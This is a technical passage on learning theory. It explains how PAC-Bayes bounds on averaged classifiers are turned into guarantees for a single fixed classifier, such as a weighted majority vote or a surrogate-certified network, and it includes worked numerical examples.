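A learner may want the vote at the centre of the posterior instead of a random draw. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, derive a guarantee for such a fixed classifier h from an averaged bound. Let a be the posterior's mean error on the examples that h gets right, and b its mean error on those that h gets wrong. Then

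R(ρ) = b · R(h) + a · (1 − R(h)), so R(h) = (R(ρ) − a) / (b − a).

An averaged bound gives an upper limit on R(ρ), but we still need lower limits on a and b. If h is the majority vote under the posterior's weights, it errs only when voters with at least half of the weight are wrong, so b is at least 1/2. Since a ≥ 0, this gives the familiar result that the error of h is at most twice R(ρ).

Using the actual weights can tighten the bound further. Suppose three voters have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. No group has a total weight between 0.5 and 0.6, so b is at least 0.6. A mean error of 10% then limits the vote's error to 16.7% instead of 20%. With many voters of varied weights, some group's total is usually very close to one half, and the gain disappears. Leblanc and Germain also treat Dirichlet and Gaussian distributions over the weights. Their bounds for single classifiers were up to twice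 as tight as those of popular methods, though the classifiers were sometimes less accurate.

The general identity holds for any classifier, but the lower limits are hard to obtain for classifiers other than votes. Estimating a and b from data with PAC-Bayesian bounds requires h to be fixed before seeing the sample and to make neither too few nor too many mistakes on it. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) notes that the framework does not directly cover a network whose weights are the mean of the posterior. The paper instead starts from the exact difference between that network's loss and the mean loss of networks drawn from the posterior.

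Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the target network unchanged and certify a simpler surrogate. The target's true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the probability that the two give different labels. Estimating that probability requires new examples but no labels. If the surrogate's error is certified to be at most 5% and the new examples bound the disagreement at 2%, the target's error is at most 7%. This combined bound fails with probability at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. They apply the method to networks as large as the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify product reviews. With labels for the new examples, one could test the target directly, so the method is most useful when labels are much harder to get than unlabelled data.
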